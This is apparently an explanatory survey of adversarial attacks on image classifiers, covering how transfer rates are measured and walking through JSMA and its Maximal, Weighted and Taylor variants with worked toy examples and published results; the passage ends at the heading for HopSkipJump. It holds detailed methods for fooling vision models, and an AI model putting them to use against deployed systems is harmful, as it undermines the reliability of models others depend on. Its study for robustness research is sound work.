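# JSMA, HopSkipJump and the transfer of adversarial attacks between models

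## Adversarial examples and what it means for one to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. An adversarial attack is a procedure for making such inputs. Most of the research concerns images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but labels it a gibbon after a faint pattern of noise is added. Some adversarial examples also fool models they were not made for, which is called transfer. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a model may still be able to fool it with adversarial examples made for a similar one.

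JSMA (the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2015, uses a model's derivatives to choose a small number of pixels to change. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), needs only the model's output labels. No published study appears to measure the transfer of these two attacks side by side, so any comparison has to rely on separate studies. Those studies use different models and count transfer in different ways, and the way of counting affects the results a good deal.

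### What a classifier computes

Take a grey image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The top row is 0.6, 0.4 and the bottom row is 0.5, 0.3, so the image is the list x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3). A toy classifier sorts such images into "vertical", "horizontal" and "diagonal", according to which pair of pixels is bright. It computes one score per class:

- vertical: 10 × (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄) = 4
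- horizontal: 10 × (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) = 2
- diagonal: 10 × (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄) = 0

These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, which gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The label is the class with the highest probability, here "vertical". A deep network computes its scores through many layers and millions of weights, but it then applies softmax and picks the label in the same way.

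Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Many attacks instead hold the weights fixed and change the pixels to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input contains a derivative for each pixel, whose sign shows whether raising or lowering that pixel's value would increase the loss.

The horizontal score minus the vertical score is 20 × (x₂ − x₃). As long as the diagonal score stays lower, the label switches from "vertical" to "horizontal" when the second pixel becomes brighter than the third, so the images with x₂ = x₃ form the decision boundary between the two classes.

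### How large is the change?

Two different perturbations push the toy image over that boundary.

| Change | Vertical / horizontal / diagonal scores | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second pixel up by 0.12 | 2.8 / 3.2 / −1.2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Second pixel up by 0.06, third down by 0.06 | 2.8 / 3.2 / 0 | 2 | 0.085 | 0.06 |

L0 distance is the number of features changed. L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. L∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature, regardless of how many others change. The one-pixel change is smaller in L0 distance, but the two-pixel change is smaller in L2 and L∞ distance.

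Each pixel in a colour image has three channels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that JSMA counts changes to each channel separately, so a pixel altered in all three counts as three changes, while their own L0 attack counts it as one. They also concede that none of the three distances perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

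### Access and goals

Chen and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker can get from the model. A white-box attack uses the weights, which let the attacker compute derivatives. A score-based attack uses only the probabilities the model outputs, and a decision-based attack uses only the label. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, adds a grey-box case in which the attacker lacks the weights but knows the architecture or has similar training data.

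An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, the target class, and usually has to change the input more. On the toy image, the nearest point labelled "horizontal" is about 0.071 away in L2, while the nearest point labelled "diagonal" is about 0.141 away. The choice of target class therefore affects the results, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest.

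Attacks also differ in what they hold fixed. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the label, which is how Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, set out the general problem:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the label of } x+\delta \text{ is wrong}$$

A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size ε in advance and does as much damage as it can inside it:

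$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y)$$

Here L is the loss and y is the correct label. The natural measure of a fixed-budget attack is its success rate, while for a minimum-norm attack it is the distance to the adversarial example, since a good minimum-norm attack succeeds on nearly every input if the perturbation can be large enough. A table that lists success rates for both kinds of attack without the perturbation sizes is therefore of very little use for comparing them.

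### The attacks that serve as comparisons

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

With ε = 0.06 on the toy image, FGSM raises the second and fourth pixels, lowers the third, and leaves the first unchanged because that pixel counts equally for all three classes. The horizontal score (2.6) then exceeds the vertical one (2.2).

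Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), from Kurakin and colleagues' *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) starts from random points within ε of the original image and projects the result back into that range after each step. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The library *Torchattacks* (2020) implements PGD for L∞ and L2, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

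DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is a minimum-norm attack for L2. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, computes the distance to each class boundary, and steps to the nearest one. The toy classifier is linear, so one step is enough. The score gap is 2 and its gradient has length 28.3, so the step has length 2 / 28.3 = 0.071. On a deep network, DeepFool repeats the step until the label changes. In their experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just across the boundary.

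The Carlini–Wagner attack, usually abbreviated C&W, searches for a small perturbation and a wrong label at the same time. It minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

where Z holds the scores and t is the target class (the L2 version squares the distance). The attack repeats the search with different values of c, looking for the smallest that still works. With κ = 0 it has no reason to go further once the target class has caught up with its rivals; a larger κ asks for a clear lead, at the price of a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner proposed such high-confidence examples specifically as a test of transfer.

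Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), needs only the model's output scores. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, without estimating a gradient. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein (2020), runs four attacks within one fixed budget: two forms of PGD that set their own step size, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack. It counts the model as fooled on an input if any of the four succeeds, so the evaluation doesn't depend on any single attack working.

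JSMA and HopSkipJump fit among them as follows.

| Attack | Needs from the model | Distance | Goal | What it fixes or minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Weights | L∞ | Mainly untargeted; a targeted form exists | Fixed budget |
| I-FGSM, PGD | Weights | L∞, L2 | Either | Fixed budget |
| DeepFool | Weights | L2, extends to others | Untargeted | Minimum norm |
| Carlini–Wagner | Weights | L0, L2, L∞ | Targeted | Minimum norm |
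| JSMA | Weights | L0 | Targeted | Stops at success or at a cap on changed pixels |
| Square Attack | Scores | L∞, L2 | Either | Fixed budget |
| AutoAttack | Weights (scores for one component) | L∞, L2 | Untargeted | Fixed budget |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | L2, L∞ | Either | Minimum norm |

In this table, JSMA and HopSkipJump differ both in the access they need to the model and in which distance they keep small. If one transferred better than the other in an experiment, either difference could be the reason.

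### Transfer, and what to divide by

The attacker makes an adversarial example on one model, called the source model or surrogate, and then tries it on another, the victim model. The example transfers if the victim misclassifies it too. For targeted transfer, the victim must return the target class. Papers often call the victim the "target model", a term unrelated to the target class. A source model trained on labels obtained by querying the victim is called a substitute model.

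The access column above describes what an attack needs from the model it runs on. In a transfer experiment, that is the source model, and the attacker may have no access to the victim. HopSkipJump is an odd subject for such experiments because Chen and colleagues designed it to query the victim directly, and they list its independence from transfer as an advantage. To measure its transfer, a researcher has to run it on one model and then test the resulting adversarial examples on another.

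Suppose a researcher attacks 1,000 images and 900 of the results fool the source, a direct success rate of 90%. Of these 900, 300 also fool the victim. The transfer rate is 33% if we divide by the 900 successes and 30% if we divide by all 1,000 images. The gap is small because the attack rarely fails on the source, and it would be much larger with a weaker attack.

| | Fool the source | Also fool the victim | Share of successes | Share of all 1,000 images |
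|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack | 900 | 300 | 33% | 30% |
| Weak attack | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10% |

The two attacks swap places depending on whether the transfer rate is calculated over successes or over all images, and both choices are valid. The rate over successes measures how often an adversarial example transfers once it exists, while the rate over all images measures how often the whole procedure works for an attacker. But the 200 images on which a weak attack succeeds are probably easy ones, close to a boundary in both models, which raises its rate over successes.

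A third way of counting is to feed all 1,000 results to the victim, including the 100 that failed on the source. If 40 of those 100 and 300 of the other 900 fool the victim, its error rate is 34%. The general formula in Guo and colleagues divides successes by the "total number of adversarial examples", and readers have to check whether a given paper includes failed attempts in that total.

Many papers report the victim's accuracy under attack instead, but this doesn't show the attack's effect unless the accuracy on clean (unaltered) inputs is also given. A victim with 66% accuracy under attack has lost 29 points if its clean accuracy was 95%, but only 4 if it was 70%. The simplest remedy is to start from images that both models label correctly. Testing with random noise of the same size also helps distinguish the effect of a transferred attack from that of ordinary damage to the image.

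### The first reports

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported transfer between neural networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They worked mostly with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their white-box minimum-norm attack under L2 fooled each source model on every image, so the transfer rate is the same whether it is calculated over all images or only over those that fooled the source model.

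Their first experiment shows why the clean error matters. Examples made for one linear classifier produced 22.7% errors on a second, heavily constrained linear classifier and 3.9% on a network with two hidden layers. But the second linear classifier already misclassified 21.2% of its clean training images, while the network misclassified none, so most of the 22.7% was probably not caused by the attack.

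In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained the source model on one half, along with a victim that had different layer sizes. They trained a second victim, with the same layer sizes as the source, on the other half. Both victims misclassified 2.1% of the clean test images.

| Input to the victim | Error, same training half, different layer sizes | Error, other training half, same layer sizes |
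|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbations that fool the source (average size 0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Size here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for these 784-pixel images is the L2 distance divided by 28. The noise rows show that not just any disturbance of this size causes these errors. Between the first and third rows, the perturbations follow the same directions further, and the error on the second victim rises from 5.9% to 43%. Interpreting a transfer rate in later work therefore requires knowing the perturbation size as well as the denominator.

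Goodfellow and colleagues also found transfer on MNIST with FGSM, which takes much less computation. They compared an ordinary network with a larger one of the same type that they had trained partly on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. FGSM caused 89.4% errors when run directly on the ordinary network and 17.9% when run directly on the defended one. Examples made on the ordinary network caused 19.6% errors on the defended one, slightly more than the direct attack, so the single FGSM step evidently missed some errors that were possible within its perturbation limit.

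In the other direction, examples made on the defended network caused 40.9% errors on the ordinary network, more than twice the 17.9% they caused on the defended network itself. Dividing 40.9 by 17.9 would give a "transfer rate" of 228%, because many of the inputs that fooled the ordinary network had failed on the defended one. The published totals are not enough to work out how many inputs fooled both.

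They also checked whether models make the same mistake, which targeted transfer depends on. They generated FGSM examples on a deep network and tested them on softmax regression, a simple linear classifier. The linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network on 54.6% of the examples that fooled the deep network, and on 84.6% of those that both models got wrong.

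## How JSMA chooses which pixels to change

JSMA makes an adversarial example for a chosen target class by raising a few pixels to full brightness, two at a time, until the model outputs that class. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) contrast it with attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, which combines each pixel's effects on all the classes into one number. JSMA computes each pixel's effect on every class separately, so it can look for pixels that raise the target class's score while lowering the scores of the others.

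### The forward derivative

A network with M input features (the pixels, in a greyscale image) and N classes gives an output F_j(x) for each class j. The forward derivative is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Mathematicians usually call it the Jacobian, which is what the "J" in JSMA stands for.

$$\nabla F(x) = \left[\frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}\right]_{i=1..M,\ j=1..N}$$

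Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its input using the chain rule. They differentiate the first hidden layer with respect to the input, then work forward one layer at a time. This requires the architecture and the weights, but not the training data. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, computes the same values with ordinary gradient calculations, one for each class.

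An attacker can use the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its inputs to find where a small change will have a large effect. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with a two-input network they trained to compute logical AND. At the input (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, which rounds to 0, but at (1, 0.43) it outputs 0.95, which rounds to 1. The derivative with respect to the second input is very large between these two points and close to zero when either input is near 0.

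The forward derivative is easy to write down for the four-pixel classifier in the previous section, because each score is a sum of pixels, each multiplied by 10 or −10. The target class will be "horizontal", and the last column adds up the derivatives for the other two classes.

| Pixel | Brightness | Vertical | Horizontal (target) | Diagonal | Sum of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
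| 2 | 0.4 | −10 | 10 | −10 | −20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

### The saliency map

The saliency map condenses this table into one score per pixel for the target class t. When the attack works by raising pixel values, the score is

$$S^{+}(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

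The two sign conditions in the first line require that raising the pixel does not lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. A pixel that meets both conditions gets a score equal to the product of the sizes of these two effects. The product favours pixels with a moderate effect on both over pixels with a large effect on one and very little on the other. For example, derivatives of 2 and −2 give a score of 4, while 10 and −0.1 give only 1.

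In the toy image, only pixel 2 has a positive score, 10 × 20 = 200. Brightening pixel 1 raises "horizontal" just as fast, but it raises the other two classes equally, so it would not bring the attacker closer to a "horizontal" classification.

An attack can also work by lowering pixel values. Both signs then reverse:

$$S^{-}(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} > 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} < 0 \\[2ex] \left|\dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\right|\,\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

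In the toy image, darkening pixel 3 raises "horizontal" and lowers "vertical", which is what the attacker needs. But it also raises "diagonal" by as much as it lowers "vertical", so the sum over the other classes, and therefore the score, is zero. The map gives "diagonal" as much weight as "vertical", although the model assigns "diagonal" a probability of only 0.016. A later variant of JSMA corrects this weakness.

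### Why the attack searches for pairs

Papernot and colleagues found the two conditions too strict for single pixels, since very few pixels meet both. They therefore add up the derivatives of two pixels p and q and apply the conditions to the totals:

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\ \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

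When raising pixel values, JSMA chooses two pixels at a time. For each pair, α is the sum of the two pixels' gradients for the target class, and β is the sum of their gradients for all other classes. Among pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, JSMA picks the one with the largest −α × β. "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" gives an example of two pixels that each fail these conditions alone but meet them as a pair.

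| | Effect on the target class | Effect on the other classes | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | No, the other classes rise slightly |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | No, the target class falls slightly |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Yes, with a score of 26.55 |

JSMA selects pixels in pairs because one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other, such as slightly raising the score of a class other than the target. Larger groups would let pixels compensate for each other more, but the number of combinations to search grows with every added pixel.

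The pair rule can also be stricter than the single-pixel rule. In the toy image, pixel 2 passes alone, but none of the six possible pairs passes, because every partner cancels one of pixel 2's two effects. This rarely matters with hundreds of pixels, since such a pixel can usually be paired with one that has almost no effect.

### Changing the pixels, and when to stop

The version that Papernot and colleagues ran on digits repeats the following steps:

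1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score all pairs of pixels still in the search and pick the best pair.
3. Add a fixed amount θ to both pixels.
4. Remove from the search any pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the model now outputs the target class, if the number of rounds has reached its cap, or if no pixels are left to search. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The cap comes from the maximum distortion Υ, the percentage of pixels the attacker is prepared to change. Each round changes two pixels, so for an image of 784 pixels the maximum number of rounds is

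$$\left\lfloor \frac{784 \cdot \Upsilon}{2 \cdot 100} \right\rfloor$$

At Υ = 14.5% this allows 56 rounds, or 112 pixels.

Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, which turns every chosen pixel white. They had also tried smaller and negative values, but the attack then changed more pixels. With θ = 1, the attack removes each pixel from the search after changing it. The search is greedy and never undoes a poor choice, so the final set of pixels may well be larger than necessary.

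JSMA also doesn't try to keep the change to each pixel small. The single-pixel rule would raise pixel 2 of the toy image from 0.4 to 1, although any value above 0.5 gives the label "horizontal". The L0 distance is 1 either way, but the L2 and L∞ distances are 0.6, six times the 0.1 needed to reach the boundary.

### Logits or probabilities

The formulas work with any set of class outputs, but the choice matters. Papernot and colleagues took derivatives of the logits, the scores before the softmax. On clean digits, their network was so confident that it gave the wrong classes probabilities below one in a million. The softmax is almost flat there and very steep near the decision boundary, so its derivatives vary enormously in size and are a poor guide to how the network responds to each pixel. Carlini and Wagner later measured this effect for a loss built on the softmax output. Its gradient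 averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the original images and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial examples, roughly half a million times as large.

Using logits also keeps the second sign condition from being redundant. Probabilities always sum to 1, so whatever the target class gains, the other classes lose. The two conditions would then be equivalent, and the score would be the square of the target's derivative. Logits have no fixed sum, so they can all rise together, as they do for pixel 1 of the toy image.

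Experiments in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) contradicted these sensible arguments on ordinary networks. Wiyatno and Xu ran both versions without a cap, raising pixels with θ = 1, and for each image counted only the target class that took the fewest rounds. Both versions succeeded on every image, but the average number of features they changed was very different.

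| Undefended network trained on | Derivatives of probabilities | Derivatives of logits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.9 | 52.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 17.5 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 15.5 | 42.2 |

The derivative of the target's probability suggests why. Writing Z for the logits and F for the probabilities,

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = F_t\left(\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

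When JSMA uses softmax probabilities, it weights each class's logit by that class's probability, so very unlikely classes have almost no influence on which pixels it picks. The version that uses logits directly picks pixels partly to lower the logits of classes that are already unlikely.

Multiplying by F_t is also the formula's weakness. If the target's probability is small enough, every derivative is practically zero and the attack cannot compare pixels. This happens with defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network so that its outputs become extremely confident. Against networks that Wiyatno and Xu had distilled, the probability version succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images, 2.6% of Fashion-MNIST and 4.5% of CIFAR-10. The logit version still succeeded on all of them, which Wiyatno and Xu note conflicts with Carlini and Wagner's findings. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and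 Wagner that they had switched to probabilities when they tested JSMA against the same defence. A low success rate for JSMA on a very confident network may therefore only mean that the attack used derivatives of the probabilities instead of the logits.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, which labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They began with ten images, one of each digit, and set no limit on the number of changed pixels. The attack made the network classify each digit as every other digit, in all 90 combinations, whether it raised or lowered pixel values. When they started from a black image instead, the pixels the attack brightened formed a recognisable digit for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the saliency map does find features related to the class.

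The main experiment used 30,000 images, 10,000 each from the training, validation and test sets. Nine target classes per image gave 270,000 attempts, all with θ = +1 and a cap of 14.5% of the pixels. The attack reached the target class in 97.10% of them. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32. The average over all attempts was 4.44%, because failed attempts ran up to the cap. Papernot and colleagues chose the cap after seeing that higher ones hardly improved the success rate, so most of the remaining 2.9% would probably have failed with a higher cap too.

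Lowering pixel values worked much less well than raising them. In 9,000 attempts the success rate was 64.7%, with 3.62% of pixels changed on average. "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" suggests that lowering pixel values removes information the network needs to recognise any class. A simpler reason may also be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so an attack that can only darken pixels has far fewer to work with.

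Success also depended on the original and target digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. We would expect part of this pattern from an attack that only adds ink, since extra strokes can make a 1 look more like an 8 but not the reverse. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and explain the pattern differently. For difficult pairs, most of the extra pixels went into getting the image out of its original class, and reaching the target from there took about the same effort as for other pairs. The network classifies some digits more confidently than others, and moving images of those digits out of their class takes more work.

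They also looked for a way to predict difficulty before running the attack. Their "adversarial distance" is the share of features that have a score of zero in the first saliency map:

$$A(x,t) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\left[S(x,t)[i] > 0\right]$$

A value near 1 means that hardly any pixel helps. The value was computed using pairs of pixels instead of single ones, then averaged for each pair of digits. The averages showed a pattern similar to the difficulty measured by running the attack with nine different caps on the number of pixels it could change.

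Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants online to test whether people could still read the altered digits. Participants named the digit correctly for 95.3% of unaltered images, about 90% of images with fewer than 14.29% of pixels changed, and 71% of images above that level. The researchers conclude that humans cannot perceive the perturbation, but their test does not support this. They asked participants whether they saw a digit and which one, but not whether the image looked tampered with, even though pure white dots scattered on a black background are easy to notice.

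The 97% figure also comes from a single network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran JSMA with the same cap and θ on their own LeNet. It reached the target class in 87.34% of attempts on test images, changing about 45 pixels per successful attack. They attribute the lower rate to their model's higher accuracy. When they trained a less accurate model and attacked it on the first 1,000 test images, the rate was 96.7%.

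| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | JSMA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 98.93% | 99.41% | 97.10% |
| Combey and colleagues, main model | 99.98% | 99.49% | 87.34% |
| Combey and colleagues, second model | 99.34% | 98.94% | 96.7% |

Test accuracy is very unlikely to be the explanation, because the first two networks are within a tenth of a point of each other. The main model stands out in how closely it fits its training images, but three networks are too few to show whether that is the reason. A ten-point difference between two attacks in two different papers could easily come from the networks alone.

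Training on adversarial examples made with JSMA has an effect of similar size. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 of these examples to the training set and retrained the network. In their preliminary results, JSMA's success rate fell by 7.2% and the distortion it needed rose by 37.5%.

### The cost of comparing every pair

JSMA is quick on images of digits, where Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per adversarial example. But the attack scores every pair of features again in each round, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

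| Image | Features | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32×3 | 3,072 | 4.7 million |
| Reduced ImageNet, 64×64×3 | 12,288 | 75 million |
| ImageNet, 224×224×3 | 150,528 | 11.3 billion |
| ImageNet, 299×299×3 | 268,203 | 36 billion |

An ImageNet image at the common size of 224×224 pixels, with three colour channels, has 192 times as many features as an MNIST digit and about 37,000 times as many pairs of features. The attack may also need more rounds. If it still had to change 4% of the features, it would need about 3,000 rounds instead of 16.

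Memory is an even tighter limit than time. CleverHans scores all pairs in a single operation on a table with one row and one column per feature. One such table of 32-bit numbers takes up about 2.5 megabytes for an MNIST image but would take up about 91 gigabytes for a 224×224 colour image, and the code builds several of them. Removing used pixels from the search doesn't save memory, because CleverHans leaves them in the table and only adjusts their values so that they can't be chosen.

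Carlini and Wagner gave up on running JSMA on 299×299 ImageNet images for this reason. They put the work at 2³⁶ operations per step, which amounts to counting each pair in both orders. Considering only single pixels would take less computation, but they report that it dramatically lowers the success rate.

Processing images in batches also makes JSMA faster. Combey and colleagues needed 3,964 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images one at a time and about 250 seconds in a single batch on the same machine. Batching does not shrink the table for each image, however. Researchers can also reduce the computation by using smaller images. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) tests JSMA on CIFAR-10, house numbers and the 64×64 version of ImageNet, and finds that it changes considerably more pixels than the Carlini–Wagner attack.

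If JSMA uses probabilities instead of logits, it does not need to search over pairs. The score of a pair is the square of the sum of its two target derivatives, so the best pair always consists of the two pixels with the largest derivatives, which can be found in one pass over the features. This shortcut loses no accuracy, but using probabilities brings back the problem of vanishing derivatives on confident networks.

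A more drastic simplification is to leave out the other classes while still using logits. On GitHub, HIT1180300227 noticed in *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack* that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another widely used library, picks features directly from the gradient. A maintainer agreed that the code neglects the terms for the non-target classes, and guessed that these are small in many applications. The user's own results suggest that the shortcut can work, since it reduced a network intrusion detection system's accuracy from 90% to 20%. But on the toy image it would rate pixel 1 as highly as pixel 2, even though brightening pixel 1 raises all three scores equally and so doesn't change the prediction.

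Two papers that report results for "JSMA" may have run different algorithms if they used different libraries. Nearly all measurements of the full pair search come from images of 32×32 pixels or smaller, but newer attacks that change few pixels run on full-size images. For example, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) allows 50 changed pixels in a 224×224 image.

### Maximal JSMA

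JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class and whether to raise or lower pixel values, and a bad choice of either can make the attack slower or cause it to fail. Wiyatno and Xu remove these requirements in two stages. Their non-targeted version lowers the model's output for the true class and stops when the model predicts any other class. It swaps JSMA's two saliency maps, using the map for lowering pixels when it raises them, and vice versa.

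In each round, Maximal JSMA scores every pair of pixels for every class, including the true one, and considers both raising and lowering their values. It then makes the change with the highest score. For example, it may brighten two pixels in one round to promote a wrong class, then darken two others in the next to weaken the true class. It records the direction in which it has moved each pixel so that it doesn't move the same pixel back and forth.

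On test images that the networks had labelled correctly, and with no cap, the probability version of Maximal JSMA succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST and 99.9% on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It changed an average of 14.9, 18.7 and 17.4 features respectively. Ordinary targeted JSMA changed a similar number, but only because Wiyatno and Xu counted the easiest target class for each image. An attacker would have to try all nine target classes to find the easiest one, while Maximal JSMA needs no such trials.

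They also tried smaller steps, with θ = 0.1 and no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.5. On MNIST the average L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71, while the number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5 and the success rate fell slightly to 98.2%. Saturating the pixels therefore favours a low L0 distance, and an attacker who cares more about how the image looks can use smaller steps.

### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

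Combey and colleagues keep the target class and change the scores. They start from a case in which the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, class 2 a probability of 0.49, class 3 a probability of 0.01 and all other classes zero. To reach class 2, the attacker needs to bring down class 1. Ordinary JSMA gives equal weight to the derivatives of all the other classes, including those that have no probability left to lose. Weighted JSMA multiplies each one by the class's current probability:

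$$S^{W}(x,t)[i] = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{k\neq t} F_k\,\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The sign conditions are the same as before, except that the weighted sum replaces the plain one. Unlike the original conditions, they guarantee that a small enough change raises the target's probability. In the toy image, the weighted version for lowering pixels gives pixel 3 a score of about 85, where the original gave zero, because the rise in "diagonal" now has almost no weight. Pixel 4 still fails, as it should, because darkening it raises "vertical" as fast as "horizontal".

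Taylor JSMA adds a second correction by multiplying each derivative by 1 − x_i, the most the pixel can still increase. A pixel already at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, however large its derivative. Between two pixels with equal derivatives, the method picks the darker one. The name refers to the Taylor expansion, in which a derivative times a distance approximates the change in the output.

The comparison below covers the test images that each network labelled correctly, with every wrong class as a target. All three attacks searched for pairs of features and could run for at most 56 rounds, which limited them to changing 3.7% of the features in a CIFAR-10 image.

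| | JSMA | Weighted | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, features changed per success | 44.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10, features changed per success | 46.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 |

The averages probably understate the improvement because they include only successes, and the weighted and Taylor versions succeed on additional, presumably harder images where ordinary JSMA fails. The extra multiplications add almost no time per round, and because the attacks need fewer rounds, Taylor JSMA finished the 1,000 MNIST images 1.4 times as fast as ordinary JSMA.

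Combey and colleagues then applied the same weights to the attacks of Wiyatno and Xu, on a network that classifies 32×32 images of German traffic signs. They used the first 1,000 test images and kept the cap at 3.7%.

| Attack, with any wrong label as the goal | Success rate | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.7 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted, weighted | 95.31% | 17.6 | 760 |
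| Non-targeted, Taylor | 96.87% | 15.9 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 19.0 | 7,470 |
| Maximal, weighted | 99.37% | 15.5 | 6,302 |

Weighting helps in both families, and the Maximal attacks succeed more often but take longer to run. Plain non-targeted JSMA took nearly five times as long as the weighted version, although the success rates and feature counts imply only about 1.3 times as many rounds. Some of that gap must come from the implementation, so the success rates and the numbers of changed features are a safer basis for comparing these attacks than run times. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed fewer features than any of them, 13.6 on average, but took about 35 times as long as Maximal JSMA.

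## How HopSkipJump finds an adversarial example from labels alone

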